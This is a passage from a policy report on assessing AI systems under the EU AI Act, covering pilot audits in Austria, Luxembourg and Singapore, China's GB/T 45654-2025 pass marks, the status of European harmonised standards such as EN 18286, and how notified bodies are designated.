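Autischer and colleagues say that their exercise does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The harmonised standards weren't ready, and the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Without harmonised standards, a notified body would have to assess an emotion recognition system like theirs.

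The exercise is better evidence for the value of running a system as well as reading about it. It also shows the importance of being able to fix the faults found in testing. In an earlier attempt, the researchers could only list the original software's faults because its developers had abandoned it. This time they rebuilt the network, but a company that rents a language model cannot rebuild the model.

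The list that Buscemi and colleagues compiled at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden includes a check for overconfidence, in which the assessor reviews whether a model's confidence matches its performance. The list breaks the AI Act down into 11 requirements, 48 narrower ones and 66 checks. Seven of the 11 requirements follow ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission before the Act existed. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

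Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, and none of the 13 concerns human oversight. An assessor would therefore confirm that a nurse can override the triage assistant but would not have to measure how often nurses do so when it is wrong.

The researchers illustrated the list by applying about 40 of its checks to software that looks for cyberattacks on the computer networks inside Scania's vehicles. Some entries describe finished work, such as a test with simulated attacks, while others are instructions for later, such as watching for changes in network traffic. The paper gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or verdict on the software.

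The list helps an assessor remember what to check, but most of its checks have no pass mark. One is to verify that the provider has applied fairness metrics to protected groups. If this check is read literally, a recruitment tool could pass it even if the metrics showed that the tool rejected twice as many women as men. Neither the Austrian nor the Scania paper reports hours or costs.

### Outside testers in Singapore

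Singapore has run the largest of these trials, and the closest to third-party assessment of systems built on general-purpose models. According to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI, including banks, a hospital, an airport and a maker of recruitment software. The foundation is a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

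Every application in the pilot had to be in use or intended for use, and had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application as well as any model inside it. The pilot left out checks of companies' procedures, which make up much of a conformity assessment.

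The organisations using the applications decided which risks mattered. Most chose the risk of inaccurate answers. Offensive or harmful content and breaches of industry rules came next, followed by unfair bias and then inadequate transparency towards users. Letting the organisations choose was sensible for a voluntary trial with little time, but under the AI Act a provider couldn't leave out the risk of discrimination just because it was more worried about accuracy.

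In a case that closely resembles the recruitment tool, the testing firm Fairly examined MIND Interview's software for screening and evaluating candidates. It calculated impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Combining sex and race can reveal a disadvantage that doesn't show in the separate figures, for example if the software treats women well on average but not Malay women. The pilot report doesn't give the ratios that Fairly found.

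#### What the tests required

Many of the tests took the two sides a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 100 hours would cost $20,000, far less than the $300,000 to $600,000 estimated for the most limited kind of frontier AI audit. But each test covered only a few risks, and most used a few hundred cases.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Ready-made test sets were useful for general problems such as toxic language, but they couldn't show whether a bank's chatbot answered correctly from the bank's own documents. Testers therefore had to create their own test data. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one firm invented different types of user and generated many questions each might ask. Another firm wrote prompts about religious and racial sensitivities in Malaysia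 for a chatbot that serves the public there.

Other problems were less common. In five cases confidentiality restricted what the tester could see, in four the tester couldn't follow the application's intermediate steps, and in three the results were hard to repeat.

Scoring the answers also took judgement. Language models judged answers in 13 or 14 of the cases (the report's table and text give different counts), and people did so in about as many. Some common measures were ambiguous. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source document supports everything in an answer, or only that nothing in the answer contradicts it. A detail that the document never mentions would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second. Two testers could therefore report different scores for the same application without either making a mistake.

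Testers can also get the statistics wrong. In a guest article in the report, a testing firm's co-founder writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but it means outsiders can't tell whether any of the 17 applications did badly.

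#### A hospital's medical summaries

The best-described case is a tool at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital. The tool summarises the reports from a colonoscopy and the laboratory examination that follows, and recommends when the patient should have the next check. It runs on a fine-tuned version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the tool on about 100 anonymised reports from past patients, for which medical experts had written the correct answers. The work took the hospital and SoftServe around 30 hours.

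SoftServe first compared eight facts the tool had extracted, such as the number of polyps, with the experts' answers. It then compared the tool's recommendation with the correct one under an American clinical guideline, which SoftServe had turned into a short computer program.

The scores are confidential, but one public finding is that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Different facts can lead to the same recommendation, so a miscounted polyp doesn't always change the date of the next check. An assessor who looked only at the recommendations would have missed these errors, and the same mistake could harm another patient. The test also showed that SoftServe's own program didn't cover some unusual cases.

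The test has several weaknesses as a template for certification. The hospital changed its instructions to the model to make the output easier for software to compare, so SoftServe did not test exactly the version that doctors would use. SoftServe also suggested improvements to the tool, so it was partly an adviser. The test covered only 100 reports. Even if the tool made no errors in them, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, and AI Verify Foundation reports that such a small sample could not capture the variety of real documents.

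Neither organisation presents this as a medical device assessment. In the EU, software that recommends when a patient needs another colonoscopy would probably count as a medical device and need to be assessed by a notified body.

#### Since the pilot

A permanent successor began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It also pairs companies with specialist testers. In one of its cases, impress.ai tested its recruitment application with the firm Asenion, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World*.

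In October 2026 IMDA announced a programme to accredit third-party testing firms, as participants in the pilot had asked. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* reports that IMDA also published a four-step guide to testing AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. These checks matter because an agent can produce a correct answer after opening files it had no permission to read.

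### China's fixed pass marks

In Singapore, each tester and customer agreed on their own measures. China has a national standard with numerical criteria, GB/T 45654-2025, published in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must register these services, and the standard supports both registration and testing. The standard is recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, unlike the mandatory labelling standard.

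The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion and harming the national image to violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Others include breaches of copyright and privacy. Two more, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, apply to specialised services such as medical information.

To prepare the main test, the assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates it at least monthly. There are two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The reference methods in the appendix then set these samples and pass marks:

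| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Generated content, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
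| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |

It is a good idea to test a model on both questions it should refuse and questions it should answer, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first kind and fail the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass simply by blocking these subjects.

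The 90% mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, measured on what the model produces before any further processing. The provider must also screen what users type, so the share of bad answers in everyday use may be lower.

A more serious problem is that the pass mark covers all 31 risks together. A medical chatbot's bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about grossly inaccurate content, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. The chatbot could get all ten wrong and still score 99%. Such a score would be almost worthless as evidence of the triage assistant's medical safety.

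The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is useful during development, but the final test needs different questions.

The requirements apply to providers, while authorities and third-party evaluators may use the standard as a reference. Providers must have a procedure for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update. Several companies that offer such services, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard alongside universities and state bodies. Their experience probably made the tests more practical, but they also had influence over the pass marks for their own services.

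The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the standard, questions how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. The standard sets out tests but contains no results, so it doesn't show how enforceable those measures are.

### What took the effort, and who set the criteria

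Assessors made the most progress where an expert could say what the right answer was. They could count misread expressions, wrong facts in a medical summary and questions that a model should have refused to answer. They could also confirm that a document or procedure existed. None of the four cases provides a tested way to decide whether the remaining errors were acceptable for the people affected.

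Preparing the test usually took more effort than running it. The Austrian researchers had to find out who was in their photographs before they could compare groups, and the hospital needed busy specialists to label old reports. Much of this work can't be reused for a different purpose. A thousand labelled emergency cases would help every maker of triage software but would be useless for testing a recruitment tool.

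The trials also differ in which parts of the test the assessor had to invent. In Austria, the assessor had to set the pass mark. In Singapore, the testers often had to devise the cases and the measures as well. SoftServe could take the correct recommendations from a clinical guideline, but the guideline doesn't specify how many wrong summaries a hospital may tolerate. In China, the pass mark is fixed but the assessor writes the questions, so a service that scores 92% on easy questions could be worse than one that scores 88% on hard ones.

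The two European cases are weak evidence about general-purpose models. An emotion recogniser with four possible answers is much easier to test than a chatbot, and its developers could inspect it, relabel its data and retrain it. The Singapore pilot shows that outside firms can test finished applications without controlling the underlying model. But those firms worked for willing customers, chose a few risks to test and kept the scores private. A notified body would have to assess every requirement and be prepared to refuse a certificate.

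## Which standards exist, and which would still have to be written?

The assessors in Austria and Singapore had to invent pass marks, test cases or measures because no standard supplied them. In the EU, writing such standards is the job of CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité. Only one of the 18 can help a provider of a high-risk system show compliance with the AI Act by the route the legislators intended, which is citation in the Official Journal.

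### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the Act existed. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request and lists ten subjects: risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC have to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

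CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which was only ten weeks after the decision. They had already reported significant delays in September 2024.

The Commission wants the standards to include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. It defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform its task, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is one of several possible measures. The standards should also set out suitable accuracy measures for particular kinds of system where justified.

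The request covers only high-risk systems, and its annexes never mention general-purpose models. Article 40(1) of the Act allows harmonised standards for those models too, and a developer who followed one would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. The request's scope may be narrow because the Commission first set it in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and the 2025 decision deliberately kept it. The triage company can therefore expect standards on how to manage its assistant, but none on what the model's developer has to document or tell it.

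The decision expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk rules apply. EU law defines a harmonised standard as one adopted on the basis of a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the decision if any drafts are unfinished by then. It did this once before, in 2025. A replacement could also add general-purpose models.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

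EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. The draft was open for public comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer adamleonsmith. CEN-CENELEC closed the final vote on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists 12 July as the date the standard was adopted and 14 October as the date it was cited in the Official Journal.

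The standard has to cover everything in Article 17 of the Act, including procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reports and record-keeping, as well as a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff. Article 17 also mentions security of supply, which matters to a company that rents its model from a developer. The maker of the recruitment tool, for example, could write down who tests a replacement when the developer retires the current model, who approves the switch and who informs the employers.

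#### What the citation presumes

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity with the Act, especially with Article 17. But it is doubtful whether the citation gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) applies the presumption to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and Article 17 is in Section 3. Similarly, one recital of the Commission's request links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, while Article 17 appears only in the recitals on what the standards should contain.

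Read literally, the Act therefore gives the maker of the recruitment tool no presumption that its quality management system meets Article 17, even if the system follows every clause of EN 18286. The Commission's decision to cite the standard can't widen the presumption, because the Act defines its scope.

In practice, it may matter little whether following EN 18286 gives a company a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission may cite a standard only if it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, so an authority would find it awkward to argue that a company had followed EN 18286 and still broken Article 17. But with a presumption, the authority would have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains on its web page about the standards. Without one, the company would have to prove that it conformed.

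The citation might still give a presumption of conformity with the duty to keep technical documentation. That duty is in Article 11, which belongs to Section 2, and the Commission wanted the quality management standard to help cover it. If the standard's Z annex maps clauses to Article 11, a provider who follows those clauses could claim the presumption for the requirements they cover. The *OJEU Citation EC Checklist* from ETSI, the third European standards organisation, confirms that a presumption extends only to legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption would not extend to how accurately or fairly the tool ranks applicants, because a quality management standard doesn't set the results a tool must achieve.

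### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies know a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The European Commission considered using it for Article 17 but rejected it. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission cites "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in the overall objective of their management systems.

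| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Compliance with a provider's duties under the AI Act | Responsible management of AI, in line with the organisation's own objectives |
| Meaning of risk | Probability and severity of harm, as in the Act | Effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| Controls | The provider can't pick and choose | The organisation selects from a list and justifies what it leaves out |
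| Relation to the Act | Cited in October 2026 | None |

Suppose the maker of the recruitment tool expects unfair rankings to cost it €20,000 a year in lost customers, and a remedy to cost €100,000. The risk looks worth taking if judged by the company's own objectives. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts, however little it costs the company. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on people, so a conscientious company might reach the same decision under either standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it more freedom.

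Even without these differences, the certificate would be weak evidence about the tool, because it concerns the organisation. An auditor who samples the company's projects may look at the records of an office chatbot and not those of the recruitment tool. The company may also have obtained its certificate before it built the tool.

A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again to meet EN 18286. According to adamleonsmith, the draft of EN 18286 had annexes that map its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. An assessor could accept existing procedures for training staff or controlling documents and concentrate on how the company judges risks and which controls it has left out.

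### Where the other standards stand

The table lists the main standards relevant to high-risk systems. Statuses dated July 2026 come from Portail Qualité. The last column describes what a provider that rents its model would still lack, even with a good standard.

| Requirement | Standard | Latest status | What is lacking for a system built on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 | Control over the developer's own procedures |
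| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Out for comment, May 2026 | Limits for acceptable risk |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Under development, July 2026 | Access to the model's training data |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Out for comment, October 2026 | A way to correct bias inside the model |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, May 2026 | A dependable version number from the developer |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, November 2026 | Facts that only the developer knows |
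| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 | Evidence of how often users notice fluent but wrong answers |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 for images, ISO/IEC 23282 for language | Under development, July 2026 | Pass marks for particular uses |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development, July 2026 | Control over the developer's servers |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 | A duty on the developer to give assessors access |
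| Certification schemes | ISO/IEC 42007 | Under development, July 2026 | An actual scheme, because this is guidance for people who write schemes |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 42119 series | Under development, July 2026 | Pass marks for particular uses |
| Risks of generative AI | ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Under development, July 2026 | Requirements to certify against, because this too is guidance |

The Commission requested a standard on robustness, but none of the main European drafts on the Luxembourg list has that word in its title. ISO and IEC have published a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, but an international standard gives a presumption of conformity only if CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it.

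A published draft may also fail to satisfy the European Commission. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and, according to the Commission, found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The drafts have changed since then, and JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on how the standards relate to one another.

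The officials used a checklist that the Commission will apply again before it cites a standard. Two of its criteria are that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. The draft on risk management will be hard to reconcile with the first criterion because it lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commission could accept the draft anyway, on the ground that no single limit suits every use. It could also cite the standard with a restriction, which would leave providers without a presumption of conformity on that point.

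### What somebody would still have to write

Standards could close some of the gaps in the table, but others are legal, since no standard can force a developer to give an outside assessor access to its model.

#### A form for information about the model

A provider and a developer need to agree on what the developer will disclose. ISO/IEC 12792 supplies a vocabulary for this but no minimum content. A standard form could require:

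- the exact version of the model and the date until which the developer will keep it available;
- the tasks and languages tested, with the number of cases and errors for each;
- known weaknesses and excluded uses;
- the training data relevant to the provider's use;
- how much notice the developer gives before a change;
- which of these statements an independent body has verified.

If a standard form required figures for Polish, an assessor could reject an entry such as "performs well in European languages". Developers might welcome the form too, since completing it would be less work than answering a different questionnaire from every customer.

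#### Rules for reusing evidence

Composite evaluation, as used for bank cards, would let notified bodies share evidence about a model instead of each testing it from the beginning. A standard for AI would have to specify who may produce a reusable report, under what settings, and when the report expires.

It would also need a procedure for checking that the results still hold inside the finished product. Suppose a report on the model gives an error rate of 3% for medical conversations in Polish. If the triage company's notified body runs 200 similar conversations through the assistant, it should expect about six errors. If the 3% rate still applied, 14 or more errors would occur in less than 0.5% of such checks. A notified body that finds that many should therefore stop relying on the report and do its own full test.

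#### Test methods with a stated confidence

Two companies may both report an error rate of 1%, one after finding one error in 100 cases and the other after finding 100 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the first company's true rate could be as high as 4.7%, while the second's could be only as high as about 1.2%. A standard should require companies to report this upper limit, so that a small test can't look as good as a large one with the same error rate.

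The same standard would have to set rules on points that a provider could otherwise exploit, including how to count prompts made from one template, how to check an automated grader, and whether the provider has to report tests that it ran and discarded. These rules could go into the ISO/IEC 42119 series because they apply to any use of the system. The pass mark would have to vary with the use, and the request allows CEN and CENELEC to write specifications for particular sectors. Emergency medicine would be a good candidate because doctors can agree on many of the correct answers.

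#### Thresholds for change

Providers have no agreed test for whether a new version of a rented model counts as a substantial modification. A standard could limit how much performance may drop for each group of users. It should require comparing the new version with the one originally assessed, so that a series of small losses can't add up unnoticed.

This would take more testing than providers may expect. Suppose the assessed version ranks 97% of patients correctly, and the company has to show with 95% confidence that a new version is at most one percentage point worse. If the two versions are equally good, the company needs about 3,600 separate cases for each version to have an 80% chance of passing. If the limit is two points, about 900 are enough. Running the same cases on both versions usually reduces the number, but the company has to repeat the test for every group that has its own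 limit. Writers of the standard would have to choose between strict limits that few small companies can afford to test and loose ones that allow real deterioration.

#### Marking tests

A test standard for watermarks and signed metadata would specify the false-positive rate, the samples and the changes to apply to them, such as how far to crop an image and how strongly to compress it. Buyers could then compare results from the same test instead of relying on each provider's own benchmarks.

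The Commission's request doesn't cover marking. Even if it did, a standard would give no presumption of conformity with Article 50, because that article is in Chapter IV of the Act, which Article 40(1) doesn't cover. A standard would still help the code's signatories demonstrate "low error rates", but the legislators would have to amend the Act for it to give a presumption of conformity.

#### Rules for a certification scheme

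A certification scheme is the set of rules certifiers follow to assess one kind of product, so that certificates from different certifiers mean the same thing. It specifies what the certificate covers, which tests the certifier performs, how it reaches a decision, how often it rechecks the product and when it must withdraw the certificate.

The request covers procedures for both providers who assess themselves and outside assessors, and prEN 18285 is the draft standard for these. ISO/IEC 42007 is intended to provide a framework for developing schemes. Someone would still have to write the scheme for triage software, or for recruitment tools whose makers want a voluntary certificate.

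If a system uses a rented model, the certificate should name the system, the version of the model and the provider's instructions to the model. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate can run for up to five years for regulated products and four for Annex III systems, but a developer may retire a model much sooner. A scheme could therefore make the certificate lapse when the named version is no longer available, unless the provider has passed the test for a change of model.

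### Faster drafting and its price

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up delayed standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before it went out for public comment as usual.

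National standards bodies normally vote again after the public consultation. Under the new procedure, CEN and CENELEC can skip this formal vote if the result of the consultation is positive. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. For instance, if a trade union pointed out in the consultation that the human oversight standard ignored night shifts, the first version could still go to the Commission uncorrected. Once the Commission had cited that version, providers could rely on it in law until a corrected one replaced it.

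The boards accepted this trade-off in order to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026. The work has slipped so far that the draft bias standard went out for comment only in October 2026. EN 18286, which did go through a formal vote, took eleven and a half months from the start of public comment to its citation. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited in September or October 2027, leaving providers two or three months to apply it before the rules start. Skipping the vote would shorten the process somewhat.

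### Common specifications as the fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if, for example, CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or their standards do too little about fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no harmonised standard on the subject and expect to cite none within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard.

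The deadline passed in August 2025, but the last condition is harder to meet while draft standards are in circulation. In February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. To fill the gaps, it might issue guidance, which is quicker to write than common specifications but gives no presumption of conformity.

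Common specifications would work better for setting limits to protect fundamental rights than for defining test methods, which need many specialists and frequent revision. The Commission can't use them in place of the missing standards for general-purpose models, because Article 41 requires it to request a standard first.

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their standards can determine how a provider shows that it respects people's rights. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, expects the interpretation of fairness in the bias standard to shape what compliance with the Act means. Her examples are two decisions about how Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the delivery discriminatory in February 2025, and France's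 equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

Those bodies judged a particular practice under discrimination law, after the campaign group Global Witness investigated it. The writers of a standard must choose a measure of bias before anyone knows whom a system will affect. Their choice doesn't replace discrimination law, since the presumption of conformity covers only requirements of the AI Act, and a rejected applicant who learned of an unfair ranking could still sue. But it influences every tool built to the standard.

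In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the process. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

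The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The Commission replied that both principles apply only once it has cited a standard, that a draft has no legal effect before then, and that publishing the working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission's reading of the judgments is defensible, but it gives the public full access only after the main choices have been made. People can comment on a draft during the public consultation, but they don't learn who argued for which clause.

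The European Commission also said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and that it checks each finished standard against the Act. The European Parliament and the member states can formally object after a standard is cited. As evidence of balance, the Commission pointed to a survey by a JTC 21 task group, according to which more than half of the experts are from civil society, public authorities or academia, or are independent.

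That figure is less reassuring than it seems. It combines four groups with different interests, and "independents" could include consultants paid by companies. It counts people, but their influence also depends on whether they have time to attend meetings and write drafts. Outsiders can't check the figure either, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission has a good argument that the work needs people who build AI systems, but that doesn't justify keeping their employers secret.

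In April 2026 the Ombudsman asked to meet Commission staff to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency (Anjinho, 2026). Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and made non-binding suggestions on how to do so. The title of the announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), emphasises that request.

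More openness would make it easier to see whether a company had shaped a clause in its own favour, but the choice between two definitions of fairness would still not be a technical question. One solution is for the standard to specify how to measure selection rates for men and women, including the sample and level of confidence required, and for the Commission to set the difference that triggers an investigation or makes a tool unacceptable. The Commission would first consult equality bodies and the people affected. Its limits would still be contentious, but voters and courts would know whom to hold responsible for them.

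The rules for the standards bodies may also change. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law includes transparency and inclusivity requirements, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which works on standardisation policy. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, and JTC 21 may finish the first AI standards before they do.

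## Who could carry out the assessments, and how reliable would they be?

The call-centre company needs a notified body for its emotion recognition software, and the triage company needs one for its medical device. However good an organisation is at testing AI, a member state normally has to designate it before it can do either job, and the designation covers only the kinds of system the organisation has shown it understands.

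### How an organisation becomes a notified body

The European Commission's *Article 28* requires every member state to have at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates suitable ones and monitors them afterwards. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. Officials who assess an applicant must not make the final decision on it, and the authority must not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it oversees.

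Suppose a testing company in Austria wants to assess emotion recognition systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 29*, it applies to the Austrian authority and describes the assessments it offers, the procedures it follows and the types of AI it claims it is competent to assess. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise must document its competence in another way.

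If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under *Article 30* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it isn't. Two weeks is very little time to judge a company's competence in a new field, so other governments will mostly have to trust the accreditation body.

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets the conditions for designation. The testing company must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The company, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that could compromise their judgement, such as consultancy. If the testing company advised the call-centre company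 on how to make fewer mistakes with older callers, it would later judge the results of its own advice.

A notified body must also have permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the requirements for high-risk systems. It may use outside specialists, but it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work. Article 31 doesn't specify how many staff a body needs, what qualifications they must hold or how much liability insurance it must carry. Harmonised standards for assessors could fill in some of this detail. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 32 Presumption of Conformity with Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*, a body that meets such standards is presumed to satisfy the Article 31 requirements they cover.

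The independence rule could be hard to satisfy when a system runs on a model rented from another company. The model's developer earns money each time a hospital uses the triage assistant, so it arguably has an economic interest in the assistant. A testing company that gets a third of its income from evaluating that developer's models might not be independent enough to assess the assistant. Since only a few developers supply the leading models, many of the people who know these models best will have worked for one of those developers.

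Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up the authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany planned to reuse the authorities that already designate bodies under product laws. For example, the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its web page *Notification* that it would designate bodies for AI in radio equipment because it already does so for radio equipment in general. This saves time, but an authority that knows how to judge a radio laboratory may not know how to judge a company that tests language models.

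### What the codes in Annex XIV mean

The July 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The codes come in three groups:

| Group | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that covers the system | AIP 0102 for toys, AIP 0111 for medical devices |
| AIB | The kind of biometric system | AIB 0201 for remote identification, AIB 0203 for emotion recognition |
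| AIH | The underlying technology | AIH 0202 for machine learning on signals and audio, AIH 0301 for generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models |

A notified body needs one code for the product or biometric use and another for the technology. The call-centre software recognises emotions and runs on a general-purpose model, so its notified body needs AIB 0203 and AIH 0301. A body with AIB 0203 and AIH 0202 could assess an emotion recogniser trained from scratch on recorded voices, but not the call-centre software, because AIH 0202 excludes systems based on general-purpose models. The triage assistant needs a body with AIP 0111 and AIH 0301.

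The codes are much more specific for older technology than for newer. Machine learning other than generative AI has five codes, which separate text, images, sound and other kinds of data. A single code, AIH 0301, covers all generative AI, from chatbots to video generators. A body could therefore qualify for this code through experience with text and then assess software that processes speech. The notifying authority can prevent this only by asking which systems the applicant has tested.

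Agents are also hard to classify under these codes. AIH 0401 is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". If the triage assistant began ordering blood tests by itself, it would be an agent, but AIH 0301 would already cover it because it runs on a general-purpose model. A cautious provider would choose a body with both codes. The Commission can revise the list of codes through delegated acts, without a new law.

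### Interim powers for existing product bodies

Bodies that already assess products don't have to wait for designation under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 43(3), a medical device body may also check a device against the AI Act's requirements if an authority assessed the body's independence, integrity and AI competence as part of its medical device designation. A body that an authority examined in 2021 may have shown that it understood medical software, but it is unlikely to have shown much understanding of language models. The number of bodies that can use this power may therefore be well below the number designated for medical devices.

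These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment leaves some doubt about whether their interim power continues after that date. A recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in late January 2028. The rules for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, so on this reading the power would expire six months before most providers needed it. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Since a recital can't override an article, a body that applies on time can reasonably argue that it may continue while the authority considers its application. The amendment doesn't settle what happens if the authority rejects the application.

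The Medical Device Regulation gives an idea of how long designation might take. Bodies could apply from November 2017, and the first designation came in January 2019, 14 months later. At that pace, a body that applied on the last possible day would get its designation in March 2029.

To avoid duplicate work, a body may submit a single application under both laws if the product law provides for one. Biometric systems have no interim arrangement, so the call-centre company needs a body with a full designation.

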